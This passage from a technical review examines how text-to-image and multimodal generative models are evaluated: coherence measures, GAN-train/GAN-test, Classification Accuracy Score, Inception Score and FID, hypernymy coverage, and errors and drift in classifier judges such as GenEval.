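| MMVAE+ | 53 | 20 | 54.7 |
| MMVAE | 72 | 34 | 154.0 |
| MoPoE-VAE | 79 | 46 | 105.4 |
| CoDE-VAE | 82 | 51 | 79.1 |

MVTCAE also multiplies distributions, and MMVAE+ adds separate latent dimensions for information specific to each modality. CoDE-VAE has the highest coherence, but its images are still clearly worse by FID than those of MVAE and MVTCAE. The trade-off between coherence and image quality has become milder but remains. Joint coherence is still much lower than conditional coherence in every model. This may be because a vector drawn from the prior can fall between the regions for two digits, so that one decoder produces a four and another a nine.

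*Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Vo and Valera, 2026) presents HELVAE, which gives extra weight to regions of latent space where the encoders agree. HELVAE isn't trained by leaving out modalities, yet on PolyMNIST it had higher coherence than the six other models tested, with image quality similar to MMVAE+'s. So training a model to fill in a missing modality can help but isn't necessary. On face photographs paired with text listing their attributes, the differences were small. Conditional coherence ranged from 0.315 for MVAE to 0.386 for HELVAE, but HELVAE ranked fifth of seven in joint coherence.

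The largest improvement came from MLD, a model by Bounoua and colleagues that is outside this family of models. It trains an autoencoder for each modality separately and concatenates the resulting codes. A diffusion model then learns which codes occur together and fills in the missing ones. On a set of digits with three modalities (an image, the path of the pen and a recording of the spoken name), MLD reached a joint coherence of 98.3%, compared with 48.8% for the best variational autoencoder. It generated the right spoken digit from an image 97.6% of the time and the right image from a recording 88.9%.

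MLD does not decode every modality from a single latent vector, yet it has better coherence than the models that do. High coherence is therefore not a sign that a model has one common code for "seven". This is relevant to the premise that reliable generation requires an internal representation of the concept.

### Birds without labels

All these measures need a label for the shared content, which for digits is the class. The Caltech birds data pair photographs with human-written captions that mention, for example, a white body, black wings and webbed orange feet, but nobody has marked which parts of a caption correspond to what is visible in the photograph.

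Shi and colleagues got round this by measuring how strongly images and captions correlate, after networks had turned both into vectors. Real pairs scored 0.273, and pairs that MMVAE generated together scored 0.263. The score was 0.135 when MMVAE generated an image from a caption, and 0.104 when it generated a caption from an image. MVAE's scores were all close to zero or negative. However, the task was simplified, because the models generated vectors that summarise an image rather than pixels. The pictures of birds in the examples are real photographs, which Shi and colleagues chose by finding the one with the nearest vector.

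When Daunhawer and colleagues trained models on the actual images, they could no longer compute a meaningful value for coherence and had to judge it by eye. None of the models generated images that were both good quality and true to the caption. FID didn't help, because a model can get a good FID even when its images have nothing to do with the captions.

Palumbo and colleagues, who introduced MMVAE+ in 2023, replaced the missing labels with a rule about colour. The model generates ten images for each of eight colours named in a caption. An image counts as coherent if the named colour is among its two dominant colours. Mancisidor and colleagues and Vo and Valera both adopted this approach. The scores in Vo and Valera's comparison include the following:

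| Model | Coherence by the colour rule (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 23.3 | 148.7 |
| MMVAE | 68.8 | 225.8 |
| MMVAE+ | 72.0 | 164.9 |
| CoDE-VAE | 75.0 | 176.0 |
| HELVAE | 75.0 | 157.6 |

A model that ignored the caption would still score about 25% under this rule, because any image has two dominant colours and so passes for two of the eight possible requests. MVAE's 23.3% therefore shows no connection between caption and image. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the two best models' 75% becomes 67.

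Each run consists of only 80 images, ten for each of eight colours, so the three-point lead over MMVAE+ amounts to two or three images. The standard deviations over three training runs are 5 points for CoDE-VAE, 9 for MMVAE+ and 10.5 for HELVAE, so the data don't establish a ranking among the three. Repeating the experiment can also change a score. MoPoE-VAE scored 58% in Mancisidor and colleagues' test and 67.5% in Vo and Valera's.

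The rule doesn't require the image to contain a bird, or the colour to be on the bird. A red smear passes as "red", and so would a red car. A brown bird among leaves can pass as green, and a grey one against the sky as blue. The rule can also reject a good picture, such as one of a small red bird on a brown branch in front of green foliage, where red ranks third.

Vo and Valera observe that MMVAE and CoDE-VAE often produce blurred birds because they average out the details specific to images. A blur of the right colour is enough to satisfy the rule, and CoDE-VAE shares first place. The rule measures what Vedantam and colleagues call correctness, for a single attribute. A score well above 25% is good evidence that a model connects colour words with colours, but it would be just as high if the model had no concept of a beak or a wing.

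## Recognisable examples and the whole range of a category

A generator that stores one perfect photograph for each of 1,000 categories can reach a round-trip accuracy of 100%, like the generator with one stored picture of each digit. Every request for "dog" produces the same photograph of a labrador on a lawn, so the generator can't show a poodle, a puppy or the same labrador from behind.

Swapping the roles of real and generated images tests whether the generator's images cover the whole category. The tester trains a classifier on the generated images and then runs it on real photographs. If the generator's dog images all show labradors on lawns, the classifier will fail on many poodles, and the generator will get a low score.

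### Precision and recall

*How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) uses both directions to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The GAN-test score is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones, which is the same as round-trip accuracy. The GAN-train score is the accuracy of a classifier trained only on generated images and tested on real ones.

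"How good is my GAN?" treats GAN-test as an approximation of precision, the share of generated images that could plausibly be real examples, and GAN-train as an approximation of recall, the share of real examples that the generator could have produced. Neither quantity can be measured directly for photographs, because nobody knows the exact boundary of the set of possible zebra pictures. GAN-test uses a classifier trained on real images, which will usually recognise a plausible zebra even if the generator can produce only one. GAN-train uses a classifier trained on generated images, so it can learn only from the variety the generator provides. Unrealistic or mislabelled images can also harm this training, so GAN-train doesn't measure recall alone.

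Shmelkov and colleagues tested the scores on altered real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added slight noise to all 50,000 training images, then repeated the test with only 5,000 of them. GAN-test was 95% both times, while GAN-train fell from 91% to 80%. When they instead turned between 1% and 20% of the pixels black or white, GAN-train hardly changed, but GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%.

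The table shows their results for SNGAN, one of the strongest GANs of the time, in per cent. The column for real images gives the accuracy of a classifier that both learns from and labels real images:

| Image collection | Real images | GAN-test | GAN-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits) | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.8 | 87.3 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 69.4 | 59.4 | 45.0 |
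| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 59.1 | 39.5 | 9.3 |

On digits the two scores are nearly equal, so a round-trip test of this generator would miss little by ignoring range. On ImageNet the judge recognised about four in ten generated images, but a classifier trained on those images recognised fewer than one in ten real photographs. Good results on digits are therefore a poor guide to results on categories as varied as "dog".

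People don't reliably see such differences. Five people compared pairs of CIFAR-100 images from SNGAN and another GAN, and chose SNGAN's image as the more realistic in 230 of 500 cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, although SNGAN scored 19 points higher on GAN-test and 18 points higher on GAN-train. Someone looking at one pair at a time also can't tell how often a generator repeats itself.

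Measuring how much the generated images differ from each other isn't enough either. Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018), in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones*, give the example of a generator that draws various black cats. Such a measure can't distinguish this generator from one that draws cats of many colours. Lesort and colleagues independently proposed training on generated images and testing on real ones. Their results varied greatly between training runs. On small pictures of clothing, the best of eight GAN runs scored 84.43%, but the average was 67.75% because some runs failed.

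### Classification Accuracy Score

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the test to the large generators of their day and gave it the name CAS. They replaced each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs with a generated image of the same category. They then trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on the generated images and tested it on ImageNet's 50,000 real validation photographs. If C_G is the classifier that learns from generator G, the score is

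CAS = the average, over real images x with label y, of 1[C_G(x) = y]

Training a classifier on generated images can test the generator because of Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x). A generator with the right distribution of images for every label also implies the right label for every image. Most generators can't calculate p(x | y), so the classifier has to learn the implied labels from samples. Ravuri and Vinyals compared the two methods using PixelCNN, which can calculate p(x | y) exactly. On CIFAR-10, the exact calculation gave 60.05% accuracy and the classifier gave 64.02%.

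They compared CAS with the two usual scores for image generators. The Inception Score is

IS = exp(average over generated images x of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y)))

Here p(y | x) is the distribution over labels that the standard Inception classifier assigns to an image, and p(y) is its average over all generated images. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much p(y | x) differs from p(y). The score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across the set. As Lesort and colleagues point out, one good image per class is enough to maximise it. With 1,000 categories, the divergence is then log 1,000 for every image and the score is 1,000, whereas real ImageNet photographs score about 332. The formula doesn't include the requested label, so swapping zebras and horses wouldn't lower a generator's score.

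FID, which also appears in the comparisons of coherence, uses the mean μ and covariance C of the vectors that Inception produces for real (r) and generated (g) images:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

FID penalises missing variety because covariance describes spread. But it pools all categories, so differences between dogs and teapots contribute to the spread along with differences among dogs. A single score also can't distinguish poor images from repetitive ones. When Shmelkov and colleagues cut their noisy images from 50,000 to 5,000, FID rose only from 27.1 to 29.6.

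These results are for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five.

| Source of training images | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09 | 91.47 | 331.8 | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.65 | 65.92 | 109.4 | 11.8 |
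| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83 | 77.59 | 43.4 | 38.1 |

BigGAN-deep, a GAN, is well ahead on Inception Score and FID. Yet VQ-VAE-2, which assembles images from a learned codebook, beats it by 12 points on top-1 accuracy. (The paper's abstract puts BigGAN-deep's losses at 27.9% for top-1 and 41.6% for top-5. These are relative losses, and the table implies that the abstract has swapped them.)

The truncation setting of BigGAN-deep shows the conflict most clearly. It limits how far the generator's random inputs can stray from their average, and a low value gives polished images that resemble each other. At the lowest value tested, the Inception Score was 339, higher than for real photographs, but top-1 accuracy was 5.11%. At the value with the best accuracy, 42.65%, the Inception Score was only 109. Ravuri and Vinyals didn't report round-trip accuracy, but an Inception Score of 339 requires a classifier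 to be confident about many of the images. So the same trained network can behave rather like the generator with one picture per category or produce a much wider range, depending on the truncation value.

Breaking CAS down by category revealed previously unreported failures. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images misclassified every real test photograph of a hot-air balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula. In six categories, including red fox and strawberry, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on real photographs. VQ-VAE-2 scored above 0% in every category and higher than BigGAN-deep in 87.6% of them. Generated balloons could be recognisable and still lead to a score of 0%, because they may all look alike or share some detail that real balloons lack and that the classifier came to rely on. Running the judge on the generated balloons would help show whether the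 generator fails to draw recognisable balloons or draws too narrow a range of them.

A high CAS can be misleading too. Ravuri and Vinyals describe a generator that returns a true sample with probability λ and otherwise returns noise that resembles no real image. The noise contributes nothing to the probability of a real image x, so the generator's p(x | y) and p(x) are both λ times their true values. The λ cancels in Bayes' rule, so the implied labels for real images are exactly right. If half the output is noise, CAS could therefore stay close to its value for real training images, because the classifier still gets many good examples and is not tested on noise. Round-trip accuracy would drop to roughly half, since the judge would label the noise correctly only by chance. A generator that copied its training photographs would do well on both tests.

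A low CAS may partly reflect how the tester draws samples. In *This Dataset Does Not Exist* (2019), Besnier, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier on 13,000 BigGAN images of ten ImageNet categories. It classified 70.6% of real photographs correctly, compared with 88.4% for a classifier trained on real images. Without changing the generator, they raised accuracy to 81.8% by replacing half the images after each pass through the data and searching for images that were difficult for the classifier. Adjusting the classifier to the statistics of unlabelled real photographs raised it to 85.6%, and a version with ten times as many passes, but no search for difficult images, reached 88.8%. The generator could evidently produce more useful variety than one random batch contained, although the extra training and the use of real photographs favour the generator in the final comparison with 88.4%.

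### Recognisability against diversity in newer generators

The CAS figures from 2019 are out of date. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) further trained Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, on ImageNet. Its top-1 CAS was 64.96% at 256 by 256 pixels and 69.24% when they generated larger images and shrank them. The second score is less than four points below the 73.09% for real photographs. In a wider comparison of classifiers, each trained with its usual method, the gap was six to eight points.

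The extra training affects how to interpret the result, because it taught Imagen what ImageNet's photographs look like, and CAS measures range against photographs from the same collection. With short category names as prompts, the original Imagen produced very poor training data. Azizi and colleagues suggest this is because a name may cover several visual concepts, or one that looks different in ImageNet. A low score can therefore mean that the generator and the test collection match a word to different kinds of images.

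They also blame strong guidance. Guidance is a setting of diffusion models that combines two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it:

combined prediction = w × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − w) × (prediction without prompt)

A guidance weight (w) above 1 amplifies the difference the prompt makes to the model's output. The images usually match the prompt better but become more alike. Azizi and colleagues found that lower guidance gave a better classification accuracy score (CAS) and a worse Inception Score.

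Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, mapped this trade-off over 54 combinations of generator, guidance and prompt wording. For each combination they generated 1.3 million training images, plus 50 test images per ImageNet category to measure recognisability and diversity. Recognisability is an existing classifier's F1 score, averaged over the categories. A category's F1 score combines the share of images generated for that category that the classifier labels correctly with the share of images given that label that were generated for the category. Diversity is the spread of the images' vectors within a category.

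As guidance rose, the images became more recognisable but less diverse. Classifiers trained on them became more accurate at first and then less accurate, and they performed poorly whenever recognisability or diversity was too low. More varied prompts increased diversity. A tester can therefore raise round-trip accuracy by turning up the guidance, even though the model learns nothing new and its images show less of the category.

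Fan and colleagues also looked at how quickly each category's results improved with more generated images. This rate correlated with recognisability but hardly at all with diversity, perhaps because diversity is harder to measure within a single category. For some categories, the main problem was that the generator failed to draw the right thing, rather than a lack of variety, and more images didn't help.

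In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, trained classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompt was just the category name, accuracy declined with newer models. The models that scored best on two standard measures of prompt-following tended to produce the worst training data.

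Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the decline to a narrow range of attractive images. Their other experiments show that texture also contributes. Some classifiers saw only estimated depth, which preserves shapes but removes colour and texture. They came much closer to the results with real training images than classifiers that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. So a model could draw dogs of every shape and still score badly because the fur looks wrong.

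Their experiment with longer prompts supports the same conclusion. Detailed captions of real photographs improved accuracy, but the generated images became more concentrated, and fewer real photographs had a generated image close to them in a space of image vectors. Accuracy on real photographs therefore can't measure range on its own. The decline is good evidence that better prompt-following doesn't make the range of generated images more faithful, but much weaker evidence that the newer models have learned less about the categories.

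### General labels

A general category includes kinds with names of their own, so "dog" should produce various breeds. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, tested this with WordNet, a database that links words to their hypernyms, or more general terms, such as "poodle" to "dog". For every hypernym of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they generated 32 images with prompts such as "An image of a dog" and used an ImageNet classifier to assign probabilities to the specific categories.

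Write A(s) for the ImageNet categories that fall under a general term s. The In-Subtree Probability (ISP) measures whether the images belong to the category at all, and the Subtree Coverage Score (SCS) measures whether they show different kinds:

ISP(s) = average over images x of Σ_{c in A(s)} p(c | x)

SCS(s) = average over images x of KL(p_s(y | x) ‖ p̂_s(y))

Here p_s(y | x) is the classifier's distribution over the kinds in A(s), rescaled to add up to 1, and p̂_s(y) is its average over all images for that term. If a term has four kinds and eight of the 32 images clearly show each one, SCS is log 4, or about 1.39. It is 0 if all the images show the same kind or if each image is an ambiguous mixture of all four. SCS is the Inception Score without the exponential, applied to the kinds within one category.

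SCS has to be read together with ISP. Because of the rescaling, an image that shows no dog at all still counts towards the spread of breeds, and SCS rose when the researchers cut the number of generation steps so far that image quality suffered. It also rewards an even spread over ImageNet's categories. The coverage measure of Vedantam and colleagues instead compares the spread with the true one, which for dogs is far from even. The results, as fractions of the maximum, were:

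| Model | ISP | SCS |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Latent Diffusion | 0.217 | 0.182 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.329 | 0.256 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.297 | 0.233 |
| unCLIP | 0.352 | 0.194 |

An open version of unCLIP drew the right category most reliably, but its images had the second-lowest variety. Human judgements of images from 20 everyday categories agreed with this result. People found unCLIP's images more diverse than those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in only 26.8% of comparisons, while the two models were about equal in how well they matched the prompt. Higher guidance again tended to raise ISP and lower SCS.

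These models are several generations old, and their ISP values are low partly because of the terms chosen. The models seemed not to have learned some words, such as "phalanger". Others, such as "convertible", have several meanings, and the models drew a different one from the one in WordNet. For "optical device", a model could draw a coherent object and still score badly. An average ISP of 0.352 therefore doesn't mean that unCLIP fails on two thirds of ordinary requests.

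### Can a narrow but typical set be enough?

Someone asked to draw a bird will probably draw a small one with a beak and two wings, perched on a branch. A request for a picture is a request for an example, and a typical example is a sensible response, so leaving out penguins isn't evidence that the person doesn't know what a bird is. Similarly, a model that draws only songbirds for "bird" may still have the whole concept.

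The model's pictures would look the same if it had learned "bird" as a name for songbirds. A similar ambiguity arose in Okawa and colleagues' experiment, where "small" could have meant "small triangle". A narrow set of images is therefore equally weak evidence that the model lacks the concept and that its concept extends beyond what it draws. Even high round-trip accuracy doesn't support the premise about the full range.

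A tester can gather more evidence by changing the request or the settings. If the model draws an ostrich when asked for "a bird that can't fly", its concept of a bird is probably not limited to songbirds. In Baryshnikov and Ryabinin's test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced more varied images with guidance of 2.5 than with 7.5, so some of its narrowness came from the higher setting. The generator with one photograph per category would produce the same dog whatever the wording or settings.

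A model that can draw a missing kind when asked for it by name may still not include that kind in the category. For "Belgian sheepdog", Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only the groenendael, the black long-haired variety, although WordNet also places the malinois under that term. Drawing a malinois on request would show only that the model has learned what a malinois looks like. Finding out whether it classes the malinois as a Belgian sheepdog would require showing it one and asking what it is, which is a test of recognition. The omission may not be a mistake, since the American Kennel Club uses "Belgian Sheepdog" for the groenendael alone. The images cover the whole category by that definition but not by WordNet's, so the tester has to choose a definition before scoring the range.

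## How far the judging classifier can be trusted

Even after the tester has settled what a category covers, the classifier can misjudge whether an image belongs to it. Some of these mistakes lower the score and others raise it, so a generator that scores 90% could be right 97% or 82% of the time.

### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

Suppose a share s of the generated images truly show what the label names. The judge accepts these images at rate t and the others at rate f, where accepting an image means giving it the requested label. The measured accuracy A is then

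A = s t + (1 − s) f

and solving for s gives

s = (A − f) / (t − f)

If the score A is 0.90 and the judge accepts 93% of correct images and 2% of wrong ones, the generator's true accuracy s is 0.88/0.91, or 0.97, so the score is too low. If the judge instead accepts 99% of correct images and 50% of wrong ones, s is 0.40/0.49, or 0.82, and the score is too high. A tester who checked only how often each judge accepts correct images would prefer the second judge.

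Testers usually measure a judge's accuracy on real images it hasn't seen before. This gives a reasonable estimate of t as long as the generated images resemble real ones, but a much less reliable one of f. Suppose a digit judge is 93% accurate and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine other digits. It will accept a neat but wrong digit about 0.8% of the time. If the generator produces shapeless smudges, and the judge's choice has nothing to do with the request, f averages 10%. If the generator draws a striped blob for "zebra" and the judge relies on stripes, f could be close to 100%. So f depends on the generator's mistakes as much as on the judge, and real images don't contain those mistakes.

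The rate t can also rise or fall. It fell steeply when Shmelkov and colleagues turned a few pixels in real photographs black or white, and it rises when a generator produces only clear, typical examples. Sometimes the formula reveals the change by giving an impossible result. With t = 0.93 and f = 0.02, a measured accuracy of 97% gives s = 1.04, so the generated images must be easier for the judge to classify than the real ones.

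### The judge in the 2017 digit experiment

The classifier that Vedantam and colleagues used to judge their digits with four attributes correctly identified the class in 91.18% of cases, the size in 90.56%, the orientation in 92.23% and the location in 100%. The mean is about 93.5%, which is the correctness one would expect a flawless generator to score.

They called the judge "a reliable way to assess" generated images. This seems fair for average correctness. The best generator in the July 2017 version scored 90.76%, less than three points below the ceiling. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong values of each attribute, f averages 3.6%, and the corrected estimate of the share of correct attributes is about 97%. This estimate also assumes that the generator is equally good at all four attributes and that the judge is as accurate on generated digits as on real ones.

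Joint scoring counts an image as correct only if every attribute is right, so it needs a much better judge. If the judge's errors on the four attributes are independent, it gets all four right in 0.9118 × 0.9056 × 0.9223 × 1, or 76%, of cases. A flawless generator would then appear to fail on about one image in four, so the uncorrected score from this judge would be badly misleading.

Vedantam and colleagues used the same judge for every model, but its error rates may still have differed between models. A person could perhaps read some of BiVCCA's blurry digits that the judge marked wrong. If so, t was lower for BiVCCA, and part of its deficit came from blur rather than from drawing the wrong thing.

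The results on unseen combinations are more reliable because the judge trained on all 240 combinations of attributes, including those missing from the generators' compositional training set. A drop on the missing combinations is therefore unlikely to come from a similar gap in the judge's training.

### Forced choice and unrecognisable images

When Daunhawer and colleagues' models drew backgrounds with no digit on them, the judging classifiers still had to assign one of the ten digits. If these choices are random, they barely distort the score, since the chance level accounts for them. They become a problem when the classifiers reliably give a meaningless image the requested label.

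Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for unrecognisable images that a classifier would label with high confidence. They started with random images, changed them slightly, and kept the versions the classifier labelled most confidently, repeating this over many generations. Their digit classifier misclassified 0.94% of real digits. Yet in fewer than 50 generations, every run produced unrecognisable patterns that it labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

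The search was harder with a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When the researchers changed pixels independently, the median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories passed 99%. With a second method, which favours regular patterns such as symmetry and repetition, the median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to that for natural photographs. Rejecting low-confidence images would therefore not have solved the problem.

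Many of these images contain a detail that distinguishes the category from others. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only p(y | x), the probability of each label given an image. The classifier divides the space of all possible images among its labels, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region for "starfish" and still be far from any photograph of a starfish.

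These networks are old, and the images came from a deliberate search. The experiment shows that f can be 100% for some kinds of wrong image, but not how often an ordinary generator would produce such images.

### Texture, background and printed words

A judging classifier can also label real photographs correctly by using cues that fail on generated images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, while 77.9% of those from the network ResNet-50 matched the texture. For the other three networks, between 57% and 83% matched the texture. Many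 of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

This kind of judge may accept a texture with no object, which raises f. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4% for a close-up of elephant skin with no elephant. The judge may also reject a good line drawing, which lowers t. The networks tested were much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and outlines, perhaps partly because they had never seen such pictures in training.

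A classifier's accuracy on real photographs doesn't show whether it relies on shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its first five guesses in 70.0% of cases. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, and its share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.18%, compared with 76.13% for the standard version. The less accurate network might well be the better judge of whether a generator draws animals with the right shape.

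Words in a picture can also mislead a classifier, which matters for a test that starts from a word. This happens with CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned from captioned images to turn pictures and matching texts into similar vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short caption for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that CLIP also reads text in the picture and uses it to classify. According to OpenAI, one internal unit responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder, a news site, describes an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note, which CLIP recognised as an iPod.

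A generator that answered every request by writing the label on a blank page could therefore do well with CLIP as the judge, even if neither model had learned what an apple looks like. Newer models are also vulnerable. *SCAM* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, on 1,162 real photographs containing misleading text. The text still caused misclassifications in state-of-the-art models, though less so in those with a larger language model.

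### Unusual combinations

The judge may be least accurate on the combinations that a compositional test most needs to check. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images. For each pair of words they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

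which is high if the two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This makes it possible to separate a rare combination from a rare word.

They then generated an image for each of 200,000 word pairs, each made up of an ImageNet category, which CLIP had to identify, and an extra object. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with PMI, and was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. This gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four CLIP models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

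In this round-trip test, Qu and Xie took the correct label from the prompt and counted every mismatch as the classifier's error. A test of the generator would count the same mismatch as the generator's error. The mismatch alone doesn't show which model was wrong. Qu and Xie do say that the generator, Flux.1-dev, produced realistic images even for unusual pairs, but realistic images can still lack the requested object.

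Their second experiment avoids most of this doubt. They pasted a small picture of another object into real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of the image. Although the main object was still there, accuracy again depended on how often the two objects appear together, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points. So when a generator scores ten points lower on unusual combinations, errors by a CLIP-based judge could account for the whole drop.

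Judging an image by asking a model questions about it, instead of having a classifier label it, doesn't necessarily help. LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP, tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whether or not that was correct. As a judge, it would tend to pass images in which the generator had failed to produce a familiar combination.

### Images optimised against the judge

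Most generators don't search for the judge's weaknesses, but they can start to if the judge's output influences which images they produce. The mildest case is selection, where a generator draws, say, 50 images for each request and submits the one that the judge rates highest. If the judge accepts 2% of wrong images and its errors are independent, a generator that never produces a correct image will have an accepted image for 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of requests.

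Training a generator with the judge's score as its reward puts the same pressure on the model. In A = s t + (1 − s) f, the reward rises when more images are correct, but also when the wrong images change in ways that raise f. Training favours whichever is easier. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the second can be easy. They adjusted pixels directly in whatever direction most increased a classifier's confidence, and reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognisable. A generator that can only make natural-looking pictures has less freedom, so reward training won't necessarily lead it to produce images that look like static.

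The correction doesn't fix the score in this situation, because f was measured before training, on mistakes that the generator no longer makes. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) tests for a subtler possible influence, whether generators that improve with the help of a critic model pick up its stylistic habits. A separate vision-language model answers four yes-or-no questions about each image to detect styles that the prompt didn't request. A concept test needs, at minimum, a final judge that had no part in training or selection.

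### Detectors and question-answering models

A classifier that gives one label to a whole image can't check whether it shows "two red apples to the left of a cup". *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a more detailed judge and became one of the most popular benchmarks for text-to-image models. Its 553 prompts cover single objects, pairs of objects, counts, colours, positions, and colours assigned to particular objects. An object detector trained on the COCO photograph collection finds and outlines the objects in each image. CLIP then classifies the colour of each object with the background masked out, and arithmetic on the objects' bounding boxes determines their relative position.

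A detector can report that it found nothing, which removes one form of forced choice, but the rules cause other errors. A suitcase under a table is likely to fail because the two bounding boxes overlap too much, and when an object has holes, the background showing through them affects the measured colour.

Other judges ask questions. In TIFA, from Hu and colleagues (2023), a language model turns the prompt into N questions with expected answers aᵢ, and a vision-language model looks at the image and gives answers âᵢ. The score is

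TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

For "a blue sheep playing with three pigs", the questions might cover the animals, the sheep's colour, the number of pigs and what the animals are doing. The score uses the correctness formula with questions in place of attributes, so an image with four pigs still gets most of the marks. The language model's questions may also miss part of a long prompt. VQAScore (Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a single question, whether the image shows the prompt, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

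### Does an old judge drift?

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether GenEval's judge still agrees with people. When GenEval came out, the judge matched human ratings on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where all the raters agreed. For the new study, three people rated every image from eight generators, giving 23,226 ratings in all. The table gives the percentage of images that the judge and the majority of raters accepted. The last column is a calculation explained below.

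| Generator | GenEval's judge | Human raters | Judge with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 68 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78 |

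For the oldest generators, the judge's score is within about three points of the raters' score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it is 17.7 points too low, a large error in a field where papers often report gains of two or three points. The judge also ranks Gemini third, while the raters rank it first.

Kamath and colleagues argue that the judge becomes less accurate as newer generators produce images less like those it learned from, which they call benchmark drift. In their example, the detector failed to find a dining table in a newer model's picture. The COCO images it learned from usually show tables from above, with chairs or people around them.

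The widening gap is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because a judge that was never very accurate would produce much the same pattern without drifting. If the judge always accepted 83% of correct images and 17% of wrong ones, which would fit the original 83% agreement, the formula A = s t + (1 − s) f gives the last column of the table. Those values are within four points of the judge's actual score for every generator. With a weak generator, the judge's wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances roughly cancel out. With a strong generator, there are few wrong images to accept, so wrongful rejections outnumber wrongful acceptances and the score is too low. This calculation doesn't rule out drift, because the agreement figure doesn't establish that the two kinds of error were equally common.

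Kamath and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing three vision-language models as judges, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. They measured how often each judge scored a correct image above a wrong one. Unlike the gap in the table, this measure doesn't automatically change as generators produce more correct images. With VQAScore, each judge did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to detect.

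Their own method, Soft-TIFA, uses one question for each object, attribute and relation in the prompt and combines the probabilities of the right answers. It declined less on newer generators. With the geometric mean, it ranked correct images above wrong ones 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

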